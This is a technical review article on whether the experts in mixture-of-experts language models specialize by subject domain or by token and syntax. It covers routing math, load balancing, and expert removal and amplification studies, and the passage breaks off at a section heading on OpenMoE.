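# Domain specialization of experts in mixture-of-experts models, and what happens when experts are removed

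## How a mixture-of-experts layer works, and what specialization can mean

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that uses only some of its parameters, the numbers adjusted in training, for any one computation. An ordinary ("dense") language model has one feed-forward network in each layer. An MoE layer has many such networks, called experts, and a small learned map, called the router, that sends each token (a word or a piece of one) to a few of them. *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) introduced the sparse layer on which later models build, and *Slicing and Dicing* (Li, Rothermel and colleagues, 2026) describes the design as standard in large language models. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report on open models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each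 token.

*RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) argues against the picture that the word "expert" suggests, in which one expert handles medical text and supplies medical knowledge, another does mathematics, and another does storytelling. If this picture were right, it would be easy to remove medical knowledge from a model without retraining by deleting the medical expert, or to shrink the model for a hospital by keeping only that expert. Shrinking models this way would have commercial appeal. *EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) points out that many applications need only a narrow range of abilities but still have to hold the whole model in memory, because the tokens of a single task together use most or all of the experts.

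Whether either shortcut works depends on what the experts do, and also on what it means to say that one of them "specializes".

### One token through the layer

A transformer, the design behind almost all large language models, turns each token into a list of numbers, called its hidden state, and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention first mixes in information from earlier tokens, so the hidden state for "cold" can differ between a clinic note and a weather report by the time it reaches the experts. The layer then adds the experts' output to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer.

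The router itself is tiny. It holds one row of weights per expert, and multiplying that row with the hidden state $x$ gives the expert's score, $h_i(x)$. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, set out the usual steps from there. A softmax turns the scores of all $E$ experts into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{h_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{E} e^{h_j(x)}}$$

The router then picks the $k$ experts with the highest values (call this set $T$), and the layer adds up their outputs $E_i(x)$, each multiplied by its own $p_i$:

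$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i(x)\, E_i(x)$$

Take a layer with four experts, two of them active, and a hidden state of only two numbers.

| Expert | Score | After softmax | In the top 2? | Output of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 0.609 | yes | (1, 0) |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.224 | yes | (0, 4) |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.136 | no | does not run |
| 4 | −1.0 | 0.030 | no | does not run |

The layer's output is 0.609 × (1, 0) + 0.224 × (0, 4), or about (0.61, 0.90). Experts 3 and 4 require no computation for this token. The layer is designed this way so that the model can store far more parameters than it uses for any one token.

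Models differ in the details. Shazeer and colleagues applied the softmax after selecting the experts, so that the selected experts' weights add up to 1 (here they would be 0.73 and 0.27). A newer method, which *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes in full, scores each expert separately with a sigmoid, a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and then rescales the selected experts' scores. These variants matter little for specialization, but one choice in *DeepSeek-V4* matters more. In the first three MoE layers of the larger model, a fixed hash function of the token's identity selects the experts, with no learned scoring. Those layers send the same token to the same experts whether it comes from a medical journal or a novel, so any link between those experts and a subject can only come from the subject's vocabulary.

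Every layer has its own router and experts, so "expert 5" in one layer is unrelated to "expert 5" in another. In OLMoE, an openly documented model, the router activates 8 of the 64 experts in each layer, which allows about 4.4 billion combinations per layer (Muennighoff, Soldaini and colleagues, 2024, *OLMoE*). A domain might have a recognizable combination of experts without having any single expert to itself.

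Much of the model lies outside the routed experts. Every token passes through the same attention layers, the same embedding table (which supplies the first hidden state) and the same output matrix (which turns the last hidden state into a prediction). Many models also have a shared expert, which processes every token regardless of the router's scores. Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) argued for this in *DeepSeekMoE* because tokens sent to different experts often need the same common knowledge, and without a shared expert, several experts would each learn their own copy of it.

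Researchers disagree on whether shared experts help. Muennighoff and colleagues found that replacing one routed expert with a shared one made their model slightly worse, and Li and colleagues saw equal or worse results with shared experts across many configurations. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model without shared experts, while the larger DeepSeek-V4 model has one shared expert and 384 routed ones, of which 6 run per token. In either design, removing every routed expert would still leave any medical knowledge stored in attention or in a shared expert.

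### Why training spreads the tokens out

If nothing balances the load, routers tend to collapse, sending most tokens to a few experts. Shazeer and colleagues noticed that the same few experts kept getting large weights, and that the imbalance reinforced itself because a favoured expert gets more training, becomes more useful, and is then chosen for still more tokens. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained a model without any countermeasure, the first layer initially sent all tokens to one expert. A second expert later received some of them, but the other experts stayed almost idle while taking up memory. Dai and colleagues add that imbalance also slows large models, which spread their experts over many devices, because one overloaded expert holds up all the others.

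The standard remedy is an extra term in the training loss. In the version that Fedus and colleagues use,

$$\text{loss} = \alpha \cdot E \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{E} f_i \, P_i$$

where $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens in the batch that go to expert $i$, $P_i$ is the average router probability for expert $i$ over the same batch, and $\alpha$ sets the strength (they chose 0.01). With four experts in perfect balance, each $f_i$ and each $P_i$ equals 1/4, and the expression after $\alpha$ comes to 1. If every token went to expert 1 with an average probability of 0.9, it would come to 3.6. Training cannot adjust $f_i$ directly, since it is a count, but it can adjust $P_i$, and the pressure to lower an expert's probability grows with the crowd already at its door. Fedus and colleagues sent each token to one expert only. For larger $k$, *Sticky Routing* (2026) counts $f_i$ as a share of all the top-$k$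 slots, which keeps the balanced value at 1.

*Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) instead proposed giving each expert a bias, which training raises when the expert is underused and lowers when it is overused. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when picking the top $k$, but the layer ignores it when weighting the outputs. In the example above, a bias of 0.1 would lift expert 3 from 0.136 to 0.236, past expert 2. Expert 3 would then run instead of expert 2, with its original weight of 0.136. DeepSeek-V4 and Beam both combine such a bias with a balancing loss within each sequence of text, weighted lightly in DeepSeek-V4 and relatively heavily in Beam. The router can therefore send a token to an expert partly because that expert was underused.

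Muennighoff and colleagues suspect that forcing roughly equal use of experts could stop them from specializing in particular domains. In a perfectly balanced layer with 8 of 64 experts active, each expert handles 12.5% of all tokens. The largest body of source code in OLMoE's training data makes up about 2.5% of the total, so even an expert that took every one of those code tokens would get four fifths of its tokens from other text. Dividing the layer into more, smaller experts loosens the constraint. With 6 of 384 active, a domain needs only about 1.6% of the text to supply all of one expert's tokens. Balancing is less strict in practice, and how much it affects any one domain depends on how many documents share a batch. Still, it would be surprising to find an expert that handles only medicine in a model with a few dozen experts per layer.

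### Measuring domain preference

Researchers usually begin by counting. A domain here means a kind of text marked off by subject, source or language, such as medicine, code or Chinese. Muennighoff and colleagues take a sample from the domain and compute the share of its tokens for which an expert is among the top $k$:

$$\text{share}(i, D) = \frac{\text{tokens of domain } D \text{ with expert } i \text{ in the top } k}{\text{all tokens of domain } D}$$

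Researchers compare the share of tokens routed to an expert with the uniform rate, $k/E$, where $k$ is the number of active experts per token and $E$ is the total number of experts. This is the share each expert would get if routing ignored the text. Suppose a sample holds 1,000 medical tokens and the layer has 64 experts, with 8 active per token. The router makes 8,000 assignments, an average of 125 per expert, so the uniform rate is 12.5%. An expert chosen for 300 of the 1,000 tokens has a share of 30%, or 2.4 times the uniform rate.

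Comparing the ratio across models requires some care because its maximum varies. An expert can receive at most all the tokens, so with 8 of 64 experts active, the uniform rate is 12.5% and the ratio can't exceed 8. In Mixtral, an earlier open model with 8 experts per layer and 2 active, the uniform rate is 25% and the maximum is 4.

A high share in one domain is also not enough to show that an expert has a preference for it. The expert in the example may take 30% of legal text and 30% of code as well, in which case it has no preference for medicine. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, correct for this by subtracting an expert's average share in the other domains from its share in the one under study. An expert has a domain preference in the proper sense when the router picks it more often for one domain than for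 others.

An expert can have a real preference for a domain and still process mostly other text. If medicine is 2% of all text and the layer is balanced, the expert that receives 30% of medical tokens processes medical tokens amounting to 0.6% of all text, while its total load is 12.5%. Medicine makes up less than 5% of what it processes, so someone who deletes it as "the medical expert" removes a component used mostly for other text.

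If all the medical text in a sample comes from multiple-choice exams, an expert selected more often for that text might be responding to the exam format rather than the medical content. Zhou and colleagues analyzed multiple-choice and free-text samples separately and found that the most important neurons (the individual units inside the experts) differed between the two formats.

### Three claims behind one word

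When a paper reports that an expert specializes in medicine, it may mean that the router tends to choose the expert for medical text, that the expert does work particular to medicine, or that the model cannot handle medicine without the expert. People easily confuse these claims, but they require different evidence, and any of them can be false while another is true.

Counting tokens establishes only preference. Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, point out that a selected expert may still contribute little, because its output may be close to zero. They measure an expert's contribution as the router weight times the length of its output vector, $g_i \lVert E_i(x) \rVert$. In the worked example, expert 1 has a much larger weight than expert 2, but expert 2's output is four times as long, so expert 2 contributes 0.90 and expert 1 contributes 0.61. Zhou and colleagues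 apply much the same idea to single neurons, multiplying a neuron's activity by the router weight and by the length of the vector it writes.

The size of an expert's output doesn't show which subject it specializes in, though, since an expert might add an equally large vector to medical, legal and culinary text. Herbst and colleagues therefore also look at which words an expert's output makes more likely. They keep this "functional" specialization separate from "routing" specialization, which concerns the tokens coming in. For example, the router would often pick an expert that only closes brackets when processing code, because code is full of brackets. A count of the router's choices would then mark it as a code expert, even though it only handles punctuation.

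An expert can contribute to medical answers and still be dispensable, because other experts may hold the same knowledge. Dai and colleagues call this redundancy and describe it as a fault of conventional MoE models. They also describe a second fault, hybridity, in which a single expert holds very different kinds of knowledge, so deleting it harms performance in several subjects at once. When an expert is removed, the router normally selects another in its place. If expert 1 were removed in the earlier example, the router would pick experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.57 and 0.35. If expert 3 had learned much of the same knowledge as expert 1, the model's answer might hardly change. An expert that runs at the uniform rate on every kind of text may also supply something that every answer depends on, including medical ones.

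Muennighoff and colleagues note that an expert with a share of 0% in a domain could be removed without affecting performance there. This holds to the extent that the sample represents the domain, because an expert that never runs adds nothing to the layer's output. But we can't infer from this how much removing an expert with a share of 5% would matter, or that an expert with a share of 60% is indispensable.

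Between those extremes, researchers have to remove experts and observe the effect. In the keep test, they keep only the experts that rank highest for a domain and check whether the model retains its ability in that domain. In the delete test, they remove those experts instead and check whether the model loses only that ability.

To run a keep test, Wang and colleagues take a small sample from the domain (the calibration data) and average the router's probabilities for each expert over the sample's tokens. They keep the experts with the highest averages in every layer, discard the rest, and score the smaller model on questions from that domain. When the removal is permanent and the aim is to save memory, the procedure is called expert pruning.

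A model can fail the keep test even if its medical knowledge is in the experts that were kept, because answering a medical question also takes grammar, arithmetic and common sense, and some of the experts that supplied those are gone. It can also fail the delete test, because copies of the knowledge survive elsewhere. A steep drop in medical scores after a deletion means little by itself, since a model that has lost a quarter of its experts may have become worse at everything. The drop has to be compared with scores from other domains and with a run that removes the same number of randomly picked experts.

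## The view that experts specialize by domain

MoE models are designed to divide a problem among several networks, so that each can specialize in one part and the router only has to learn which part an input belongs to. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026), which disputes the domain view, describes the common motivation for the design as sending each token to the experts for its domain, so that most experts can stay inactive. The router doesn't need domain labels to learn this. An expert that happens to get more medical tokens early in training becomes better at them, so training pushes the router to send it still more.

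People who hold this view today argue that the router preferentially selects a minority of experts for a particular domain, that these experts do important work there, and that engineers can find and use them. They don't claim that an expert works on a single subject. *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which defends this view, counts an expert as a domain expert if the router preferentially selects it for that domain, and finds that generalists account for most of the activity.

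### Why smaller experts should specialize more

Dai and colleagues define specialization as each expert acquiring "non-overlapping and focused knowledge". They argue that older models, with 8 or 16 experts in a layer, had too few for this because each expert had to process a great variety of text. They therefore split each expert into smaller ones. Starting from 16 experts with 2 active, they divide each expert's internal width by four, which gives 64 small experts, and activate 8 of them. The parameter count and the computation per token stay the same, but the number of possible combinations of active experts rises from 120 to about 4.4 billion. They also use shared experts to hold common knowledge, so that the other experts can specialize more.

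In tests, a 2-billion-parameter model of this kind performed about as well as a model that used GShard, an earlier MoE design, and had 1.5 times the expert parameters and computation.

This is a good argument for small experts but a weaker one for domain experts, because focused knowledge need not match a school subject. An expert that handled only units of measurement would fit the definition and be useful in medicine, physics and cooking. The better performance could also come from the extra flexibility in combining experts, regardless of what each has learned. Dai and colleagues tested specialization more directly by disabling experts, an experiment that belongs with the other delete tests.

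### What routers do in trained models

Muennighoff and colleagues measured how OLMoE's router assigned tokens from several kinds of text, including scientific papers from arXiv, code from GitHub, Wikipedia, books, and C4, a general crawl of the web. For the more distinctive sources, the router chose many experts far more or far less often than the uniform rate of 12.5%. In the first layer, one expert received nearly 100% of arXiv tokens. The shares were much more even on C4. Load balancing therefore doesn't rule out domain preference, because tokens from a narrow domain can concentrate on a few experts while general text is spread across all of them.

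Mixtral's router, by contrast, used every expert at close to the uniform rate of 25%, for every domain and in every layer examined. Muennighoff and colleagues believe Mixtral was built from a dense model, Mistral, and suspect that this explains the result, because all eight experts would have started from the same weights and may never have become very different. Mixtral's developers also found little sign that its routing depended on domain.

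Muennighoff and colleagues note that a domain can do without an expert it never uses. They also infer from the experts' strong preferences for particular domains that OLMoE's experts hold little redundant knowledge. This second claim is less secure, because two experts can receive different text and still both learn English grammar.

The arXiv expert is also less specialized than its share of arXiv tokens suggests. arXiv supplied about 0.5% of OLMoE's training tokens, so if this expert carried an ordinary load of 12.5% of all tokens, arXiv made up roughly 4% of what it processed. The training data included a second, larger collection of scientific papers, but even if the expert took nearly all of that as well, scientific papers would make up only about 15% of its load.

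The balancing loss may also explain why models like Mixtral lack domain experts. Training divides each batch of text into micro-batches, and early MoE frameworks computed the loss on each micro-batch separately. *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026) explains that the tokens in a micro-batch often come from one domain. If a micro-batch is all code, the loss pushes the router to spread code over every expert, so no expert can become a code expert. Computing the loss over the whole batch removes most of this pressure, because the router can send code to a few experts as long as it sends other text to the rest. The paper says that Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models, uses this whole-batch version, while DeepSeek-V3 balances mainly through expert biases, which also allow domain preferences.

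*Demons in the Detail* (2025) compared the two versions of the loss. Experts showed hardly any preference for domains in models balanced by micro-batch, but clear preferences in models balanced over the whole batch, where many experts received more than 20% of the tokens in a set of mathematics text. This is some of the best evidence for the domain view, since it shows that balancing by micro-batch had been suppressing specialization. It also means that Mixtral's result has two possible explanations, its dense starting point and its balancing, and the routing counts are consistent with both.

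In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2025) studied how many experts a domain needs in DeepSeekMoE, which has 64 routed experts per layer, 6 of them active for each token. Their text included English books, French questions and school mathematics. A few experts accounted for more than half of the routing decisions, and most experts showed little domain-specific activity. When the researchers used only the highest-weighted of the six experts for each token, perplexity (a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token) rose by only about 5%. The cosine similarity between the hidden states with one expert and with six was as high as 0.95 in some layers (a value of 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction).

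Both hidden states include the residual stream, the running sum that the layer receives and adds its output to, so a high similarity between them doesn't show that the experts' outputs are similar. If the running sum is (10, 0, 0), one expert adds (0, 2, 0) and the full set adds (0, 0, 2), the totals have a cosine similarity of 0.96 even though the two additions have a cosine similarity of 0.

The perplexity result doesn't have this problem, but it concerns single tokens. The highest-weighted expert changes from one token to the next, so the experiment still uses all 64 experts and doesn't show that a handful could handle a domain. The few most-used experts may also be the same in every domain. *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026) interprets the findings of Chaudhari and colleagues and of Hu and colleagues in roughly this way, as a core of experts that serves all domains plus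 some domain-sensitive experts.

There is evidence that the preferences reflect what experts compute as well as the input they receive. Zhou and colleagues found that experts with a stronger routing preference for a domain also tend to hold more of the neurons that matter for it, with median rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.71 across their models (1 would mean identical rankings). But those neurons are spread over many experts, which also contain neurons for other domains. *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) suggests that researchers may have looked for divisions that are too coarse. It used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activity into many small features, and found experts devoted mainly to front-end web code, not to code in general. That would count as specialization by subject, but extracting "the code experts" would require collecting many of these narrower experts.

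### Amplifying one expert

In *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, Do, Le and Tran (2026) picked one expert in each of ten models and tripled its routing weight, because routing counts can't show that an expert matters. They tested the models, which ranged from 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters, on 10% of the mathematics questions in MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark. All ten improved, by 3% to 45%.

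The method for picking the expert starts with the tokens of the questions. Do and colleagues call a token domain-specific if removing it would noticeably change the model's loss, meaning its prediction error. Removing tokens one by one would take too long, so they estimate the effect from the gradient:

$$r_i = \lVert v_i \odot \nabla_{v_i} L \rVert_2$$

Here $v_i$ is the list of numbers that represents token $i$ at the input, and the gradient $\nabla_{v_i} L$ gives the change in the loss $L$ when each of those numbers moves slightly. The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry and takes the length of the result. The tokens with the highest scores, a fraction $p$ that the researchers set between 15% and 50%, count as domain-specific, and the rest as common. Each expert then gets the score

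$$g(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\bigl[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\bigr]$$

where $P(e \mid D)$ is the expert's share of the domain's tokens. An expert that receives 30% of the tokens, of which 60% are specific and 40% common, scores 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.

The score doesn't compare one domain with another. A token can have a large effect on the loss without being mathematical (the word "not" in a question, for instance), so an expert that receives mostly influential tokens in every subject would rank as high for biology as for mathematics. The score also produces odd rankings when few tokens count as specific. With $p$ at 15%, an expert whose tokens are 40% specific is well above average, but the bracket is −0.2. If that expert receives 30% of the tokens, it scores −0.06 and ranks below an expert that hardly ever runs, whose score is close to zero.

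A performance gain from amplifying an expert also doesn't show that the expert stores knowledge of the domain. Amplification might instead make the model reason for longer, make it settle on an answer sooner, or correct small routing errors. Do and colleagues note that steering can produce answers with fewer thinking tokens. They don't report amplifying randomly chosen experts in the same way, which would be the natural check. They compare their method with the unmodified model, fine-tuning, and RICE, an earlier method that amplifies experts linked to "thinking" in general.

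In GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, amplifying chemistry experts raised the chemistry score from 50.2% to 79.2%, the largest gain in the main comparison. RICE, which does not look for chemistry experts, reached 78.0%, so nearly all of that gain must be available without anything specific to chemistry. In other cases, amplifying domain experts did clearly better than RICE. On mathematics in the smaller GPT-OSS-20B, it raised accuracy from 66.5% to 74.5%, while RICE lowered it to 64.7%.

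The biology results for GPT-OSS-20B are harder to square with experts that hold biology. The unmodified model scored 76.4%. Amplifying 5 or 10 experts brought it down to about 73%, amplifying 20 brought it up to 78.7%, and amplifying 50 brought it down again. When the researchers instead cut the weights of those 20 experts to a tenth, the score was 77.0%, slightly above the original. If the model depended on these experts for biology, that should have hurt. (The paper also leaves open whether the factor applies to the router's weights or to its raw scores. Raw scores can be negative, and multiplying a negative score by three would make the expert less likely to run.)

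Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, come closer to providing the missing control. They identified experts whose share is much higher on English mathematics than on general text, then favoured them in the middle layers while three models answered mathematics questions in other languages. Average accuracy rose by 1.4 to 2.6 points, and similar changes for medicine raised it by 0.7 to 1.0 points. Random or even slightly misplaced changes to the router generally made the models worse. Interference alone therefore doesn't explain the gains, which supports the domain view.

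In English, though, favouring the same mathematics experts lowered accuracy by 0.4 points in two of the models and by 2.4 in the third. Bandarkar and colleagues attribute the gains in other languages to the model making better use of experts it already uses in English. The English losses are hard to reconcile with the large English gains that Do and colleagues report, including for GPT-OSS-20B, which both groups tested. The two groups chose their experts differently and used different questions, and English accuracy was already high in the multilingual experiment, which may explain the disagreement. Testing randomly chosen experts in Do and colleagues' setup would help to settle it.

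### Domain experts and driver experts

Hu and colleagues distinguish experts used preferentially for a domain from "driver experts", which most affect the model's answer. They studied Mixtral, DeepSeekMoE and Qwen-MoE on three "domains": recognizing emotions in dialogue from the TV series *Friends*, school mathematics, and MMLU, a general knowledge test. MMLU alone covers 57 subjects, so these three are closer to tasks than to domains in the sense used here.

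Their domain score combines how often an expert runs with how decisively the router picks it:

$$S_i(D) = (1 - H_i(D)) \cdot A_i(D), \qquad H_i(D) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\bigl[-\tilde p_i(x) \log \tilde p_i(x)\bigr]$$

$A_i(D)$ is the expert's share of the domain's tokens, and $\tilde p_i(x)$ is its weight among the selected experts. $H_i(D)$, an entropy, is meant to be low when the router is certain. To find driver experts, the researchers disturb the router's scores by one unit and compare the model's predictions before ($P$) and after ($Q_i$):

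$$CE_i = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q_i(t)}$$

The sum runs over possible next tokens $t$. It is zero if the predictions don't change. If the probabilities of two possible tokens moved from 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.6 and 0.4, the sum would be about 0.09.

Hu and colleagues then multiplied the router's scores for the chosen experts by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. Accuracy in percent changed as follows:

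| Change to the router | Mathematics: Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen-MoE | Emotions: Mixtral | DeepSeekMoE | Qwen-MoE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.1 | 84.6 | 81.2 | 51.4 | 60.8 | 61.3 |
| Domain experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 54.6 | 62.4 | 62.5 |
| Domain experts lowered | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.4 | 44.1 | 55.3 | 54.2 |
| Driver experts raised | 82.1 | 86.8 | 81.6 | 56.9 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
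| Driver experts lowered | 75.2 | 75.8 | 75.0 | 43.1 | 51.5 | 50.3 |

The effects are consistent in direction, and lowering the driver experts hurts mathematics more than lowering the domain experts. But the losses are weak evidence of domain specialization. Bandarkar and colleagues found that all kinds of interference with a trained router reduce accuracy, and Hu and colleagues report neither a run with random experts nor the effect of lowering the mathematics experts on the emotion task. The gains are better evidence, because interference alone would be expected to reduce accuracy. However, raising domain experts and raising driver experts gave identical mathematics results in all three models, to the fourth decimal place. The two groups can overlap, but they aren't the same, because lowering them had different effects. The identical results therefore seem more likely to be a copying error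 than a coincidence.

With natural logarithms, $-\tilde p \log \tilde p$ never exceeds 0.37, so the first factor of the domain score always lies between 0.63 and 1, and the score depends mostly on how often the expert runs. An expert that runs constantly on all text would score high in every domain. The score also doesn't adjust for the rate expected under uniform routing, which is 25% in Mixtral and below 10% in the other two models.

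Hu and colleagues define a domain expert as one with a high score, but in their results they reverse this and treat experts with unusually low scores as the specialists. On that basis, they rate Mixtral the most strongly specialized of the three models. A low score could mean that an expert is used less in one domain than in others, which would be a kind of specialization, but showing that requires a comparison between domains. Muennighoff and colleagues compared domains and found close to uniform use of Mixtral's experts in every one, so there is little reason to accept the rating.

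### Languages

Proponents of domain specialization often cite languages as the clearest case, and early multilingual studies reported experts that mainly served particular languages. Bandarkar and colleagues examined four models using the same passages translated into many languages, so the subject stayed fixed while the language changed. They compared the router's average probabilities for each language with those for English. The difference was large in the first and last layers and small in the middle, a U-shape that was clearest in Qwen3. In the middle layers, the models routed languages they handled well to nearly the same experts as English. Routing for Bambara, which none of the models could handle, remained very different from routing for English in all layers.

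Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, blocked language-specific experts in one Qwen3 model. They measured the share of each language's tokens that an expert receives and added up these shares over ten languages. They called the expert exclusive to a language if that language's share was more than a set fraction of the total. For example, if an expert receives 40% of Swahili tokens and 5% of the tokens in each of the nine other languages, Swahili's fraction is 0.40 / 0.85, or 47%. They then stopped the router from choosing a language's exclusive experts and gave the model mathematics problems in eight languages.

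Blocking Swahili's exclusive experts in the early layers cut accuracy on Swahili from 54.8% to 6.8%, while the other seven languages lost 1.6 points on average. (The caption of the results table describes this average differently, but the numbers fit only this reading.) When Bengali's exclusive experts were blocked, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 53.6%, and the others lost 2.7 points. Blocking experts in the middle layers had much less effect, lowering accuracy by 6.8 points for Swahili and 0.8 for Bengali. In the late layers the losses were again large, at 34.4 and 12.4 points. Comparing languages is more convincing than a comparison with random experts alone would be, because it shows that the same blocked experts matter a great deal for one language and little for the rest.

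Most of the other languages barely noticed. With their own exclusive experts blocked in the early layers, Spanish and English lost less than a point, German lost 3.2, and French gained slightly. German, Spanish and French have very few exclusive experts, so there was little to block. English is the more telling case. English and Chinese have the most exclusive experts of all, yet English lost only 0.8 points and Chinese 5.6. The router can reserve many experts for a language that the model could process nearly as well without them. How badly a language needs its experts seems to depend more on whether other experts can take over, and for Swahili they evidently can't. (Engineers have also tried to prune models down to the experts for one language, which is a keep test.)

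These results may not carry over to subjects such as medicine. Languages differ in almost all their words, and Bengali and English also use different scripts, so a router that responded only to tokens would still send them to different experts. Using translations of the same passages rules out subject matter as the explanation, but not vocabulary. The U-shape is consistent with routing by vocabulary, since the early and late layers are closest to the input and output words.

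Bandarkar and colleagues compared medical and mathematical text with general English and found that routing differed most in the middle layers, though the differences were smaller than those between languages. They also found no expert that strongly preferred both a subject and a non-English language, which they interpreted as a clean separation between subject and language processing. However, their threshold was so strict that it selected only 22 mathematics experts from the 3,584 in the middle layers of Qwen3, and two unrelated sets that small could easily fail to overlap by chance.

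## The view that experts respond to words and grammar

Subjects differ in vocabulary, though less sharply than languages do. Code has many brackets, for example, and clinical notes have many dosages. On the rival view, the router chooses experts mainly by the token or its word class, so these differences in vocabulary explain most of what looks like domain preference.

This view is plausible because the router chooses experts separately for each token, and many tokens in a medical text ("the", "of", a comma) aren't medical. The survey *Mixture of Experts in Large Language Models* (2025) contrasts this with models that route a whole input at once. In those models, experts typically specialize by topic, while routing each token separately leads to finer specialization.

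### Lists of tokens, and a layer without a router

Some early evidence came from checking by hand which tokens went to which expert. *ST-MoE* (2022) reports such a check on one batch of text, using a model with 32 experts in each MoE layer. The model's encoder reads a text with some words missing, and its decoder fills in the gaps. In the encoder, one expert received a long run of commas, another mostly "the", and others received verbs ("died", "falling", "identified"), proper names, numbers, or words for colour and position. In every layer, at least one expert specialized in the markers that stand for missing words. None of the listed experts specialized in a subject such as law. But the developers selected these examples, and many other experts showed no clear pattern, so the list doesn't show how common such specialization was.

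They found nothing comparable in the decoder. They measured how widely the router spread the gap markers using entropy, which is 3.5 for an even spread over 32 experts. Entropy was 3.4 in every decoder layer but ranged from 1.2 to 2.2 in the encoder, about what an even spread over three to nine experts would give. The paper suggests that load balancing caused the difference, because the decoder balanced its load over smaller groups of tokens, and gap markers made up a larger share of each group.

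A multilingual version of the model also had experts for numbers, names and function words, but none for a language. One expert took "for" together with French "pour" and Chinese and Japanese function words. The developers attributed the lack of language experts to load balancing. They balanced the load within groups of two to four sequences, which contain at most a few languages, so the router had to spread each language over all the experts. Balancing by micro-batch suppresses domain preferences in the same way. The result is therefore weak evidence that experts respond to grammar rather than domain, because the router was not free to send a language to a few experts.

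If experts mainly serve particular tokens, a model might not need a learned router at all. Roller, Sukhbaatar and colleagues had already tested this in *Hash Layers For Large Sparse Models* (2021), replacing the router with a table, fixed before training, that assigns every token in the vocabulary to one expert. "Bank" then always goes to the same expert, but that expert still receives the hidden state, so it can treat a river bank and a savings bank differently. They put one such layer, with 64 experts, into an otherwise dense model and trained it on Reddit discussions.

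| What decides the expert | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| No experts (dense model) | 24.90 |
| Learned router, using the hidden state | 23.65 |
| Learned router, using only the current token | 23.43 |
| Fixed table, tokens assigned at random | 23.22 |
| Fixed table, assigned so as to balance the load | 23.16 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens together | 23.90 |
| Fixed table, similar tokens apart | 23.17 |
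| Fixed table, using the previous token instead | 24.16 |
| Position in the text | 25.07 |

The fixed table beat the learned router by about half a point, and by 0.63 with 128 experts. The learned router did better in some other settings, such as a model with five MoE layers of 16 experts each (23.00 against 23.21) and a dataset with a vocabulary of 267,000 words.

These results show that token identity is a good enough basis for assigning tokens to experts, but not that learned routers use it. They also cast some doubt on the idea that grouping words by kind is useful, since putting similar tokens together did clearly worse than assigning them at random. Roller and colleagues suggest that experts help most with fine distinctions between similar tokens, which requires sending those tokens to different experts. If so, an expert for verbs may exist only because verbs have similar hidden states,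 which a router that multiplies hidden states by fixed weights will tend to treat alike.

Their largest models had 4.5 billion parameters, but the method has outlived that scale: *DeepSeek-V4* uses it in the first few layers.

### Mixtral: no pattern by topic

In *Mixtral of Experts*, Mixtral's developers Jiang, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2024) looked for experts that specialize by domain. They took subsets of the Pile, a large text collection sorted by source, and measured the share of tokens that went to each of the eight experts in the first layer, a middle layer and the last layer. The shares were very similar for arXiv papers, biology abstracts and philosophy papers in all three layers. Only DM Mathematics, a set of artificially generated problems, had slightly different shares, mostly in the first and last layers. The developers attribute this difference to the dataset's narrow, synthetic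 language.

They then coloured the tokens in samples of Python, mathematics and English by expert. The word "self" in Python and the word "Question" in English often went through a single expert, even though each consists of several tokens. Indentation in code always went to the same experts, especially in the first and last layers, where hidden states are closest to the input and output words. They concluded that routing depends partly on syntax. The evidence for this is weaker than the evidence against topic experts, because it comes from a few coloured passages.

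Another of their measurements fits the token view less well. They counted how often two neighbouring tokens had the same first-choice expert, which would happen 12.5% of the time by chance. In the first layer it happened between 13.6% and 14.9% of the time, depending on the subset, but in the middle layer this rose to between 23.6% and 28.4%. Neighbouring tokens are usually different words, so a router that responded only to the word would be unlikely to give them the same expert twice as often as chance. Runs of identical tokens, such as indentation, could explain some of the repetition in code, but they can hardly explain the 24.6% in biology abstracts. By the middle of the network, the router was probably responding to something that neighbouring tokens share.

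Mixtral's probable dense starting point and its balancing may both have kept its experts alike, so a test on another model is useful. Lasy and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-OSS-20B. They ran about 10 million tokens from 16 Pile subsets through the model and checked whether each expert's tokens came from a subset more often than the subset's size would predict. For most pairs of expert and subset, the tokens did not, though a few experts had strong spikes for GitHub or arXiv. Lasy and colleagues treat these spikes as merely illustrative and count the result against domain experts, arguing that true domain experts would receive nearly all of a subset's tokens while the others received almost none. Proponents of the domain view claim much less than that. They expect roughly what the study found, a minority of experts that receive tokens disproportionately from particular domains.

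### OpenMoE: from domains down to tokens

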